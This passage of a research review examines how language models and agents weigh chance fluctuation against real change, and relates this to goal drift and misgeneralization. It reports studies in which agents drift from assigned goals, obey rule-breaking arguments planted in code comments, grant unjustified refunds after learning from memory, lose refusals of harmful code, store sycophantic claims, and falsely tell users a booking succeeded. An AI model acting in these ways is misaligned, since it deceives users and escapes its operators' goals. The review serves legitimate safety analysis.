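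Averaged over four tasks, the models picked the option that had just done better 78% to 91% of the time, depending on the model and the prompt, compared with 67% for people. Always picking that option is like having a learning rate of 1, which means treating every chance result as a change. These results contrast with those of Wang and colleagues, but the reason is unclear because the models, payoffs and feedback all differed between the two studies. Together, the studies show that language models have no single typical learning rate.

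### When feedback is always accurate

Some tests include change but no noise. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave five models and 120 people a card-sorting task. Players had to match items by color, shape or number without being told which rule applied, and the rule changed without notice after eight correct matches in a row. Over 64 rounds, GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro all made more correct matches than people, and DeepSeek-R1 did about as well as people.

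All the models except DeepSeek-R1 made more perseverative errors (applying the old rule) than other errors. People showed the reverse pattern. This is weak evidence that the models are rigid, because even a perfect player makes one perseverative error after each rule change, so a player who makes few other mistakes will have mostly perseverative errors.

When feedback is always accurate, one failure proves that something has changed, so the best strategy is to repeat a choice after a success and change it after a failure. A player with a learning rate of 1 can succeed this way without estimating noise. *Prefrontal scaling of reward prediction error readout gates reinforcement-derived adaptive behavior* (2025) used a reversal task of this kind with people, who typically made a single error after each reversal and then switched.

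In *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, Ye (2026) tested agents that used software tools over 90 turns of scheduling work. The agents had three groups of tools for the same job, but only one group worked at a time. After turns 15, 40 and 65, the working group could change without warning, and calls to groups that weren't working returned only a failure message. Ye ran each model 16 times and compared these shifts with branches of the same run in which nothing changed.

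After the first switch to a group that had never worked before, GPT-5.5 completed 87% of tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Pro 66%, MiMo-V2.5 60% and Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite 39%. GPT-5.5 did this mostly by hedging. It called all three groups on about half of the turns, so it didn't need to work out which one was reliable. Ye's accuracy score multiplies the shares of calls that went to the working group after each shift. GPT-5.5 scored 0.14 after this switch, but it also scored low, at 0.28, when the working group stayed the same. The change had a clearer effect on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which scored 0.82 when the group stayed the same and 0.38 after the switch.

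Ye then told the agents to reuse the tool that had most recently worked and to change groups after a failure. GPT-5.5's average accuracy rose from 0.14 to 0.86, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's from 0.38 to 0.74. The other two models improved much less, MiMo-V2.5 from 0.13 to 0.15 and Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite from 0.25 to 0.32. This strategy is best when tools either always work or never do. If good tools sometimes failed by chance, an agent following it would abandon them after each such failure. Ye suggests making reliability uncertain in future tests, so that a single failure would not reveal a change.

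### Change and noise in the same test

Only some of the tests combined change with noise. In *Comparing Exploration–Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 31 people and several models each chose 300 times among four options whose average rewards drifted. People came closest to the reward they would have earned by always choosing the best option. The models tended to commit early to certain options and adjusted only after seeing a lot of evidence of change. But the noise level was constant. Zhang and colleagues used a Kalman filter to calculate each player's beliefs and fitted only the rule that turned beliefs into choices, so their results don't show how fast the models learned.

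| Test | What changed | Noise |
|---|---|---|
| Sarfati and colleagues, number lists | The average jumped | The same before and after the jump |
| Wang and colleagues, reversal task | The better planet | Varied only with the chance of winning |
| Wang and colleagues, stable planets | Nothing | The same for every planet |
| Horowitz and Plonsky | Nothing | Fixed within each task |
| Zhang and colleagues, four options | Average rewards drifted | Constant |
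| Li and colleagues, card sorting | The matching rule | None |
| Ye, software tools | The working tools | None |

Unlike the bird game played by people, none of these tests varied volatility and noise independently, so they can't show whether any of the models distinguishes change from noise. A noise-blind learner could adapt after the jump in the number lists, sort the cards and find the working tools. A learner with a fixed learning rate of about 0.25 and very consistent choices would behave much like Gemini-3-Flash in the reversal task. The results do show that some language models adapt quickly to clear changes and others persist too long. Hejabi and colleagues included volatile, noisy and combined conditions in their memory tests, but they used small networks trained for those tasks instead of general language models.

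### Prompts, reasoning and newer models

The same model can behave very differently when the prompt changes. In one of Horowitz and Plonsky's tasks, Gemini 1.5 Flash chose the better option 96% of the time when each prompt listed all past results, but only 67% of the time when the results were spread over a chat. In Ye's test with five groups of cloud storage tools, GPT-5.5 called all five groups on every turn when their descriptions presented them as parts of one service, but only about one per turn when they appeared as competing providers. By contrast, Li and colleagues varied the wording and temperature (which controls the randomness of a model's output) for GPT-4o without changing its overall pattern of decisions.

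Dudley and colleagues found that information about the timing of a change can help a model without retraining. When they marked the dates of the US central bank's interest-rate announcements in the input of an existing forecasting model, it better predicted financial volatility around those dates. An agent might likewise do better if its operators told it when a supplier was about to change.

Reasoning before answering also seems to help. In Zhang and colleagues' task with drifting rewards, models did much better when prompted to think out loud, as did versions built for reasoning. Some came close to human performance. Wang and colleagues asked for single-letter answers and did not compare reasoning settings, so their reversal results may not apply to agents that reason before answering.

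Newer results support the same conclusion. *S1CogBench* (Hou, 2026) mainly tested small models that return a decision without writing any text. In card sorting, the seven open models matched 25% to 32% of items correctly, at or just above the 25% expected by chance, while people matched 50%. On a sample of 74 decisions, Claude 5.5 models that could reason before answering got 64% to 66% right, compared with 19% to 43% for the open models. The sample came from only two people's games, and Hou extracted the answers differently for the two kinds of model.

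Small models can still adapt when the better option reverses. In Hou's bandit task, Intern-Decision, a model with about 4 billion parameters, chose the new best option on 42% of the first five trials after a reversal and on 91% of trials 15 to 19. Minitaur, a model trained to imitate people in psychology experiments, chose the same option on all 800 trials. Hou did not run the Claude models on this task, and none of the tests described here included the flagship models released in November 2026. The strong results for the newest general models therefore come from card sorting, where the feedback has no noise.

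## Goal drift and misgeneralization: which cases are learning-rate errors?

In goal drift and goal misgeneralization, an agent pursues the wrong goal. By contrast, a language model that takes too long to notice which planet pays out still has the right goal, which is to win coins. One proposal is that learning-rate errors cause goal drift and misgeneralization too. An agent would drift from its goal because it mistook noise for a real change, and would misgeneralize rigidly because it dismissed a real change as noise.

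For example, suppose an agent arranges parcel deliveries, and a manager complains to it about costs just after a tense budget meeting. If the agent permanently gives cost more weight, it has mistaken a passing mood for a change of policy. Now suppose the company starts shipping medical supplies, and for weeks every complaint is about late parcels. If the agent attributes these complaints to bad luck and keeps booking the cheapest carrier, it has mistaken a change in the company's needs for noise.

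### When a goal is an estimate

An agent can have a learning rate for its goal only if it treats the goal as something to estimate. For example, it might estimate the wishes of its principal (the person or organization it works for) from messages, ratings and choices, which are imperfect evidence of those wishes. Volatility is then how fast the wishes change, and noise is how much a single message can differ from them.

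Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *HabitusMem*, describe an assistant's memory in this way. The assistant's belief about a user's preferences is proportional to

P(latest message | preferences now) × Σ P(preferences now | preferences before) × previous belief

where the sum runs over everything the user might have preferred before. The first factor describes the noise in messages and the second describes the volatility of preferences, as in the Kalman filter. The working system calculates no probabilities. A language model reads the user's history and writes each belief as a line of text, with its evidence, the situations it covers and whether it still holds. An order for oat milk "for this delivery only" therefore doesn't become a standing preference.

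Other designers set the equivalent of a learning rate by hand. Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) built *PersonaMem-v3*, a test of personal assistants, from social media activity and had to decide which preferences in the data were real. They treated isolated contradictions as noise and repeated ones as possible change. A lasting preference needed 20 points from explicit actions such as likes (one point each) or 50 points from implicit signals such as lingering on a post (half a point each). A short-term interest, such as planning a trip, needed only 3 points.

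Many agents don't estimate their goals. The goal may be a line in a prompt or a tendency in the weights, and behavior can change without the agent revising any estimate. A failure should count as a learning-rate error only if the agent was updating an estimate and a different rate would have prevented the failure.

The direction of drift also helps show whether a learning-rate error caused it. If a goal never changes and an agent updates its estimate of that goal at a constant rate *a* from signals with unbiased noise, the estimate wanders around the right value. The expected squared error settles at *a* / (2 − *a*) times the noise variance, or one ninth of the variance at a rate of 0.2. An agent that mistakes noise for real change should therefore show limited wandering in all directions, so steady movement toward one particular goal needs another explanation.

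*Drift No More?* (2025) reports that drift in long conversations levels off, and that reminding the model of its goal makes it level off at a lower point. This is consistent with the model mistaking noise for real change, but anything that pulls an agent back toward its goal would have the same effect.

### Goal drift in trading agents

In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) had language models manage a fictional investment fund's portfolio. The system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the context, set the goal of either maximizing profits or minimizing the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. The two goals required different stocks, so every purchase showed which goal the agent was following. The main drift score is how far the share of the budget spent on stocks that fit the assigned goal falls below the share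 in an undisturbed run. An agent whose share falls from 80% to 60% scores 0.2.

One experiment gave agents a goal of either profit or emissions. Over 30 simulated quarters, news articles and stakeholder emails pushed them toward the other goal but never directly instructed them to change. When the prompt simply stated the goal, four models scored from 0.51 to 0.93 with the profit goal and from 0.25 to 0.37 with the emissions goal. Drift fell sharply when the prompt called the assigned goal the agent's "one and only goal".

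Misread noise is a poor explanation for this drift, because the researchers had made all the messages push in the same direction rather than scatter around a constant wish. An agent trying to infer what the fund wanted could reasonably have taken them as evidence of a real change. The stronger prompt may have worked by telling the agent that the goal's volatility was zero, but a clearer instruction could also help an agent that makes no such estimate.

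In another experiment, the agent had to pursue profit temporarily and return to cutting emissions once the fund reached a certain size. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a profit phase of 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept to its goal almost perfectly after 64 quarters, in contexts of about 100,000 tokens. The agents failed to sell their old stocks more often than they bought the wrong new ones. Arike and colleagues count this as goal drift, but under the proposed mapping it would be rigidity, because the agents persisted with old behavior after conditions had changed.

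To find the cause, the researchers replaced the profit phase with a single repeated token of the same total length. Most drift disappeared, so distance from the original instruction was not the main cause. When they instead replaced the agent's own replies with random strings, drift rose with the number of replies replaced. Random strings contain no evidence about what the fund wants, so the agent cannot have mistaken them for a change in its goal. Arike and colleagues attribute the drift to pattern-matching, in which the agent continues the kind of behavior already in its context. They call the evidence only suggestive because most of the correlations behind it were not statistically significant. The random-string test is also flawed, because an agent that copies the strings stops trading, which raises its drift score even if it still has the right goal.

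*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) ran the simulation with newer models, which barely drifted under direct pressure. The researchers then had each model take over from GPT-4o-mini, which had drifted from profit toward low emissions over 30 quarters. In a third test, a model pursued profit for 15 quarters before the researchers changed the goal in its system prompt to cutting emissions.

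| Model | Direct pressure | After taking over from GPT-4o-mini | After the prompt changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini | Almost no drift | Returned to the assigned goal | Adopted the new goal |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Almost no drift | Continued the drift | Adopted the new goal |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | Almost no drift | Usually identified the goal but pursued it imperfectly | Adopted the new goal |
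| Qwen3-235B | Almost no drift | Continued the drift | Kept the old goal |

Qwen3-235B continued the behavior in the transcript in both tests, though the results appear to be opposite errors, a failure to adapt in one and drift in the other. In the first, the researchers had edited the original prompt without announcing a change, so an instruction to cut emissions was followed by 15 quarters of the model's own profit-seeking. In the second, the model took over from GPT-4o-mini, and an instruction to seek profit was followed by 30 quarters of drift toward low emissions. A different learning rate for the goal would not have helped in either test, because the correct goal was in the prompt throughout. Gemini 2.5 Flash followed the transcript in one test and the prompt in the other, so pattern-matching does not fully explain the errors.

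Some agents knew the right goal but did not fully act on it. In a longer version with a temporary goal, most models invested new money correctly after taking over but did not sell the old stocks. This was partly due to unclear instructions, since GPT-5-mini returned fully to its goal only when the prompt said that existing holdings counted. The results also depend heavily on the task, as most models recovered much better in a simulated emergency room where they had to put patients in order.

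Agents can also drift more readily in one direction than in another. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a rule and 12 programming tasks, and the code contained comments with arguments against the rule. When the rule favored efficiency and the comments favored security, GPT-5 mini broke the rule more and more often, and in every run from the ninth task on. With the roles reversed, it showed little drift. Unbiased noise would not produce this difference. The agents gave in more easily to arguments for values they had already learned in training, such as security and privacy. Part of this could still be inference, because a company is more likely to tighten its security than to abandon it, and an agent may know that.

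### Drift through stored memories

Agents that write their own notes fit the proposed mapping more closely, because a single event can change what they do in every later session.

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) simulated a customer service agent that stored its past cases and ratings. Its behavior was stable for 50 rounds. Then it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and by round 60 its rate of unsafe answers had jumped. According to its logs, it had concluded that refunds earn high ratings. Each check used only ten test questions, so the size of the jump is uncertain.

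The agent's mistake was to treat customer satisfaction as the company's goal. It changed its policy after one rating, which looks like a learning rate close to 1, but the rating was probably not noise. Customers like refunds, so further refunds would have earned high ratings too, and an agent that waited for ten examples would have reached the same conclusion with more confidence.

A related experiment suggests that giving memories too much weight causes part of the problem. Shao and colleagues gave seven models a record of past successes and then a new case in which the usual response would harm the user or the company. The models chose the harmful response in about 72% of cases on average, but never without the memories. Telling them to treat the memories as references, not rules, reduced this to 51%, so most of the problem remained. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026)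 describes the same mechanism, in which an agent turns behavior that worked under particular conditions into a general strategy.

Memory can also change behavior unrelated to the remembered events. A coding agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before it began saving strategies from ordinary software repairs, and 54.4% afterward. The agent wasn't misreading noise, because the repairs contained no evidence, noisy or otherwise, that its operators had become willing to accept harmful requests. Nor was noise misread in another result from Shao and colleagues, who found that safety declined gradually when models trained on data they had generated themselves, even when that data contained nothing explicitly harmful.

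Notes about users' opinions fit the mapping better. In *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), simulated users made a questionable claim in one chat, such as that throwing belongings away is never right. The agent then answered questions in a new chat, with access only to its own notes. Its answers relied on the claim in 68% of runs where it had saved the claim and 36% of runs where it had not. The agents chose what to save, so other differences between the runs could contribute to this gap, but it was still 28 percentage points when the researchers compared runs of the same task.

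In 39% of all runs, the saved note gave the claim more authority than the user had given it. A passing opinion could become a settled preference or a fact, in which case the agent had recorded noise as change. In 25% of all runs, the note no longer showed that the user was the source. A later session cannot easily correct noise recorded as change, because the note no longer shows how weak the evidence was. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) similarly found that models were more sycophantic (they agreed with users at the expense of accuracy) when they used extracted memories than when they read the full chat history.

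The agents responded to some evidence of how lasting a claim was. Under one of the two agent programs Mao and colleagues tested, agents saved 74% of claims that users presented as signed notes to remember, but only 23% of those presented as opinions. Spreading a claim over several turns hardly changed how often they saved it. This may be reasonable because repeated remarks in one short chat are not independent evidence.

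Newer models do better. Under the same program, answers relied on the claim in 71% of runs with GPT-5.5 and 15% with GPT-6 Sol. Even among the newest models, saving a claim more than doubled the failure rate. Memory isn't the only cause of such agreement, since models with no access to memories still gave sycophantic answers about 30% of the time in a control experiment in *PersistBench* (2026).

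### Feedback with a steady bias

Averaging over many outcomes reduces noise but not bias. Suppose the best level of flattery in an assistant's answers is 0 on some scale, but users' ratings favor 10. A learner with a rate of 0.2 covers half the distance to 10 after about 3 ratings and 90% of it after about 10 ratings. At a rate of 0.02, the same changes take about 34 and 114 ratings. Slower learning gives operators more time to notice the problem, but the agent still ends up at 10.

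*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) trained a small language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model tried to book tickets with a tool that returned an error the user could not see. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another, it learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence, because those users rewarded encouragement.

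The model learned this even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful advice. It learned to identify those users and gave everyone else appropriate advice. It had found a real pattern in a small part of its data, and more ratings would have made that pattern clearer. A learner that mistook noise for change would have become erratic with all users. Williams and colleagues attribute the problem to imperfect feedback and expect a more powerful training method to make the manipulation more effective.

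An agent can thus learn accurately from its feedback while its behavior moves steadily away from what the designers wanted. This is goal drift by the usual definition, but the agent has not confused noise with change.

### Misgeneralization begins with ambiguous training

The standard example of goal misgeneralization comes from CoinRun, a video game in which the player avoids obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then tested them with the coin in random places (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021). The agents still avoided the obstacles skillfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

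During training, "get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" always led to the same reward. For a learner comparing the two, Bayes' rule gives

new odds = old odds × P(reward | the coin matters) / P(reward | the end matters)

In every training level, the two probabilities are equal, so the odds never change, even after a million levels. Changing the learning rate would not help, because the levels provide no evidence about which goal is right. The agent learns to run to the right because that goal is easier for the network to learn.

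A little informative evidence makes a large difference. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels, the agents went for it far more often. Suppose a learner starts with odds of 100 to 1 in favor of the right-hand end, and each informative level favors the coin by 20 to 1. Two such levels make the coin the better explanation, at 4 to 1. Real networks need many more, but the evidence doesn't have to cover every case. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which repeated the experiment, training with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere.

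*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) includes this ambiguity in its definition of the problem. It calls a level "distinguishing" if pursuing the substitute goal there reduces the agent's reward under the true goal. The risk of goal misgeneralization is greatest when almost no training levels are distinguishing but almost all levels after release are.

The CoinRun failure did not come from mistaking change for noise. The agents' weights were fixed during the test, and their networks had no memory of earlier steps, so they could not have adapted however many coins they missed. Further learning would have helped only if the agents still received rewards and sometimes touched a coin, because otherwise they would have had no evidence that coins were rewarded.

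Later training does not always correct an early goal. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 96 agents to find one colored shape in a maze and then a different one. Afterward, they gave the agents pairs of objects to choose between. The agents still favored features of the first goal, even when the second goal did not share them. But the second set of mazes contained only the new goal object, so the agents could not learn from them that the old goal was no longer rewarded.

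When the two goals shared a feature, the agents learned less about what was new in the second. For example, an agent that already seeks red objects will find a red diamond without knowing anything about diamonds. It gets the reward it expects, so it has little prediction error to learn from at any learning rate. Brown and Young connect this to other effects in neural networks, including loss of plasticity, which would be a failure of the ability to learn rather than a misjudgment about noise.

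Rigid behavior can still be a learning-rate error. Suppose the parcel agent's usual carrier has delivered 95% of parcels on time but drops to 60% in a new city, where a rival manages 80%. At a learning rate of 0.2, the agent's estimate for the usual carrier falls below 80% after about 3 deliveries on average. At a rate of 0.02, this takes about 28 deliveries, and the agent keeps booking the worse carrier in the meantime. An agent that put most of the delays down to chance would behave this way.

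In this example, the agent's goal is still on-time delivery, but it is wrong about how to achieve it. Language models that persist with the wrong planet in reversal tasks make the same kind of mistake. If training had instead taught the agent to value the carrier for its own sake, a late parcel would not count as an error, and no learning rate would make it switch. An observer who saw only the bookings could not at first tell the two agents apart. But if someone gave both agents reliable figures for the two carriers, only the first would change its behavior.

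### Cases that are hard to classify

The mapping works best when a user's message could reflect either a mood or a lasting change. Suppose an assistant sends a user detailed reports, and the user replies angrily that they are too long. Assume a 2% chance before each reply that the user's preference has changed. A user who now wants short reports complains 60% of the time, and one who still wants long reports complains 5% of the time because of a bad day.

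After one complaint, the probability of a lasting change is about 20%. It rises to 76% after a second complaint and 98% after a third, but falls to 10% if the reply after the first contains no complaint. The assistant should adjust a little at first and much more if the complaints continue. If a user complains 30% of the time even when nothing has changed, two complaints in a row imply only an 11% chance of a lasting change. An agent can make either of the errors in the mapping here, and to avoid them it needs to know how noisy this user is.

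The calculation treats the complaints as independent. Three angry messages in one afternoon may all come from the same bad day and so provide little more evidence than one. *Preference-Aware Memory Update for Long-Term LLM Agents* (2025) combines an average over recent messages with a slower average that filters out short-lived changes. But if the balance between the two is the same for every user, the agent will react too strongly to a moody user and too weakly to a consistent one.

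Deliberate pressure is harder to handle because it can look exactly like real change. A run of errors in the same direction is the usual sign that a true value has moved, but someone who wants to redirect an agent can produce such a run by repeating a demand. In the example above, three messages would be enough. An agent that is good at detecting change may be easier to manipulate than one that adapts slowly. The agent has to judge who sent the messages and whether they come from separate sources, which it may not be able to tell from their statistical pattern. In the coding experiment, the comments included official-looking notices that anyone with permission to edit the code could have written.

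Operators can also fix a goal by instruction. If they have stated the goal exactly and only they can change it, its volatility between instructions is zero. The agent then has nothing to estimate, and its learning rate for the goal should be 0, however many emails arrive. When the operators issue a new instruction, the agent should adopt it at once, as if the rate were 1. Prices, suppliers and deadlines keep changing, so the agent needs a higher learning rate for facts than for its goal. An agent that gives every piece of text in its context the same influence cannot use separate rates for the two.

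A model that tends to follow the system prompt over a conflicting user message can still drift. When Menon and colleagues tested models with user messages that contradicted the system prompt, Qwen3-235B followed the system prompt more often than any model except GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini. Yet it was among the models that inherited GPT-4o-mini's drift.

People can also give instructions about their own future wishes. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) describes Alice, who has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. She later tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. Even if the assistant is certain that her preference has changed, it may not know which request to follow. Better estimates of volatility and noise would not settle this, because the question is which of Alice's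 preferences should count.

Finally, the agent may cause the change it detects. The Kalman filter assumes that the true value moves independently of the learner, as the bird in the bucket game does. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a system can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who doesn't want them. Bob rates the first one at −100, but it turns him into a believer, and he rates every later one at +100. A system that maximizes his total ratings over more than two steps will always convert him. It could estimate his preferences correctly at every step and still change them in a way he didn't initially want. Carroll and colleagues compared eight definitions of such a system's objective and found that each either risks rewarding unwanted influence or makes the system too cautious to be useful.

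## Do deployed agents need to separate change from noise?

Mistaking noise for change, or change for noise, explains only some cases of goal drift and rigid behavior. To avoid those cases, an agent may need a way to tell the two apart. The argument that it does has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The agent keeps learning after release.
2. Its evidence fluctuates by chance, and the things it learns about also really change.
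3. The mix of volatility and noise differs from one quantity to another and over time.
4. No single learning rate suits every mix.
5. The agent therefore has to infer the mix from its evidence.

### Which agents keep learning after release

Most language models keep the weights they had at release (Durstewitz, Averbeck and Koppe, *What Neuroscience Can Teach AI About Learning in Continuously Changing Environments*, 2025), but the code editor company Cursor retrains its coding agent, Composer, on users' reactions (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, *Improving Composer through real-time RL*). In each cycle of about five hours, Cursor collects billions of tokens of user interactions, converts the reactions into rewards, adjusts the weights and tests the new version for regressions. It can therefore release several versions in a day. In a comparison with live users, the retrained agent's edits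 stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. Cursor also retrains its code-completion model, Tab, on the suggestions that users accept and reject, an approach it describes as unusual. GitHub has improved a similar model for its Copilot assistant through separate major releases.

More agents learn through stored notes. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduced "dreaming", a scheduled process that reviews an agent's past sessions and rewrites its memory. Developers can let it make changes automatically or approve them first. According to The Decoder's *Claude's new "Dreaming" feature is designed to let AI agents learn*, one run can read up to 100 sessions and leaves the original memory intact. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) describes agents that run indefinitely and decide when to act across many sessions.

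| System | What changes after release | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Composer | Weights | Up to every five hours |
| Cursor Tab | Weights | Throughout the day |
| GitHub Copilot's edit suggestions | Weights | At each major release |
| Claude Managed Agents with memory | Stored notes | During and between sessions |
| An agent without stored memory | Context only | At every step, until the session ends |

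The first premise therefore holds for any agent that saves notes and consults them later, even if its weights never change. For an agent without stored memory, the argument applies only within a session.

### Evidence that fluctuates and shifts

Agents that operate ordinary software through its screen face both change and noise. In *Autonomous Continual Learning for Environment Adaptation of Computer-Use Agents*, Xue, Liao and colleagues (2026) tested agents on new software versions, other operating systems and different screen resolutions. These changes cut success rates by up to 51% of their original level. The feedback for learning about them was also noisy, as an automatic judge disagreed with human judges 7% of the time. Jackson and colleagues likewise found the reward signal from Composer's users so noisy that training needed large batches to make progress.

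People also change. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) surveys systems that learn from people's responses, such as phone apps that decide when to send a health reminder. Users differ in what they need and when they are free to respond, and health technology can change substantially within a few years.

How much old experience is worth keeping depends on the kind of change. In *To Retain or to Adapt?*, Lanzillota, Samiei and colleagues (2026) compared two learners on series of tasks. The joint learner kept training on data from every task so far, while the independent learner started afresh on each task and used only that task's data. The table gives each learner's average performance over the whole series, including while it was learning.

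| Series of tasks | Joint learner | Independent learner |
|---|---|---|
| Photos of the same ten classes, 2004 to 2014 | 68% correct | 47% correct |
| Five unrelated collections of images | 43% correct | 47% correct |
| Ten robot-arm tasks | 27% successful | 51% successful |

Keeping everything helped when the photos changed gradually and hurt when the tasks had little in common. A single coding agent could face similar variety, because the rules of a programming language hardly change, while a project's code changes daily and a user's comments vary with mood. But none of these studies measured volatility and noise separately for each quantity that a single agent tracks, so the evidence for the third premise is indirect.

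### How long old experience stays useful

The Kalman filter shows that no single learning rate suits every mix of volatility and noise. Lanzillota and colleagues found a similar result for models trained on a series of tasks. In their simulations, the right answer drifted at random from one task to the next, and the learner trained only on a window of the latest tasks. They calculated the best window size for tasks of different lengths.

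| Training steps per task | Best window, in tasks | Approximate learning rate per task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 173 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 17 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 |

The last column converts the moving-average window into a learning rate for the error-driven update, using the standard formula 2 / (window + 1). A long task gives the learner enough evidence about the current answer, so older tasks add mostly outdated information. When tasks are short, each gives so little evidence that averaging over many old ones is worthwhile, even though the estimate then responds more slowly to change.

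How much a learner should keep also depends on how the right answers change. It should keep everything if they stay within a fixed region, only the current task if they move steadily in one direction, and a window of intermediate length if they follow a random walk.

Old knowledge can also help at the beginning of a task and get in the way later. The joint learner starts with a useful approximation, but it ends with a compromise between all the tasks so far. When that compromise is worse than what the independent learner eventually reaches, the task length at which the two break even is

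break-even length = head start / cost of compromise per step

Here the head start is the extra error that the independent learner accumulates while catching up. If that error totals 300 units and the compromise adds 0.1 units per step, the joint learner is better only on tasks shorter than 3,000 steps. With the photos, the compromise added almost no error. The joint learner's lead shrank from 22 percentage points to 10 as tasks grew from 3,000 steps to 12,000, but it never did worse than the independent learner.

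### From a suitable rate to an inferred one

The four premises alone don't show that the agent itself has to infer the mix. Lanzillota and colleagues argue that every rule for keeping or discarding experience contains an assumption about the future. Keeping everything assumes that future tasks will resemble past ones, while keeping only experience from the current task assumes that older tasks have no predictive value. An agent needs an assumption that fits its world, but its designers can provide one. The researchers did this in these simulations by calculating the window from the known drift and telling the learner when each task began.

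An agent can also find a good learning rate without estimating volatility or noise, as Sutton's IDBD algorithm does by checking whether successive errors agree. The four premises therefore support only the weaker conclusion that something in the agent or around it must fit the learning rate to both volatility and noise. Whether the agent has to infer how much of each is present depends on how well the alternatives work.

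### Fixed rates and pooled feedback

A moderate fixed learning rate may do well enough. In the bird game, a rate of 0.5 raised the squared error by only about 11% on average over the four conditions. Chua and colleagues gave their agents linked fast and slow copies of knowledge, which also worked well in gradually changing worlds without estimating volatility or noise. The method depends on plain gradient descent, because Adam's adjustments don't preserve the differences in speed between the copies.

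A fixed learning rate adds much more error at the extremes. If a goal never changes, the squared error of a learner with a rate of 0.5 stays at one third of the noise variance, while the error of a running average shrinks toward zero. Designers can reduce this problem by choosing a separate fixed rate for each quantity, such as a low one for a user's tastes and a high one for prices. This works as long as the mix of change and noise in each quantity stays roughly constant.

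Pooling feedback from many users reduces the noise. Suppose 100 players watch the same bird, an independent gust of wind moves each bag, and the players average the landing points. The noise variance falls to a hundredth of what it was, while the volatility stays the same. The best learning rates for the four conditions, which ranged from 0.22 to 0.79, now all lie between 0.88 and 1. A fixed rate of 0.95 would give an error within 1% of the lowest possible in every condition.

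Composer's large batches can have this effect for anything its users have in common, such as a new version of a programming tool. But pooling can't show what a particular user wants or remove an error that all users share. Agents that keep notes about individuals therefore still need to separate change from noise.

### Retraining and announcements

Freezing an agent and retraining it periodically can also work. Gazi and colleagues cite an agent that beat human champions at the racing game *Gran Turismo*. Its developers trained it entirely in simulation and then used it without further learning. The opponents varied, but the game's physics and aim stayed the same.

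Where the world changes, developers have to decide how often to retrain and how much old data to include. They face the same tradeoff as a learner choosing its learning rate, but they have more time and can test the new version before releasing it. Gazi and colleagues recommend a similar cycle, in which people analyze the data and revise the system between deployments. The weights have a learning rate of zero between updates, so if the world changes just after an update, the weights won't reflect the change until the next one.

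Full retraining is not always practical. Feuerriegel (2026), in *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, studied five years of maintenance data from the engineering company Bosch, covering 25 product configurations. At that scale, it is often infeasible to keep all the sensor data and repeatedly retrain on it. Methods that learned each new configuration while preserving their performance on older ones reduced cost-related measures by more than 40% compared with the alternatives. An agent with frozen weights may also keep learning through its notes, and it would then still face much of the problem of separating change from noise.

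An agent doesn't have to infer a change that someone can announce. Xue and colleagues tested changes of this kind, since a computer can report its software version, operating system and screen resolution. After the researchers chose the new environment, their agent explored it, practiced on tasks it had generated there and updated its weights. Its success rate after such changes rose by up to 145% of its previous level.

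When a change is announced, an agent often learns only when it happened. An agent that knows about a new software version still has to learn which buttons have moved, and the judge that gives it feedback is sometimes wrong. Many changes also go unannounced. A user may never notice that their tastes have shifted over a year, and a supplier has little reason to report that its deliveries have become less reliable.

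### Locking the goal

Operators can keep an agent's goal fixed and let it learn only about facts. Anthropic's Managed Agents offer a version of this. A developer defines success in writing, and a separate grader checks the agent's work against that definition. The grader runs in its own context, so the agent's reasoning doesn't influence it. In Anthropic's tests, this setup raised task success by up to 10 percentage points over a standard prompting loop.

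Locking the standard prevents the agent from mistaking a passing complaint for a new goal. But if the company's needs really change, the agent will keep pursuing the old goal until someone rewrites the standard. So the operators have to notice the change, and they can misread a few complaints too.

A lock is also incomplete if it doesn't cover every note that the grader uses. The writing service Spiral, an Anthropic customer, scores each draft against its editorial principles and the user's voice, which the agent retrieves from memory. If the agent can rewrite that memory, learning can change the standard as well as the draft.

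Locking the goal is therefore a strong alternative when operators can state what they want and will keep that statement up to date, but it doesn't determine how fast the agent should learn about facts.

### Recognizing a situation that returns

An agent may not need to overwrite what it knows at all. In latent-cause inference, a form of structure learning, a learner sorts its experience into situations that it can't observe directly and keeps separate estimates for each. When an old situation returns, the learner can recall what it learned there. It uses Bayes' rule to judge which situation it is in:

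P(situation | outcome) ∝ P(outcome | situation) × P(situation)

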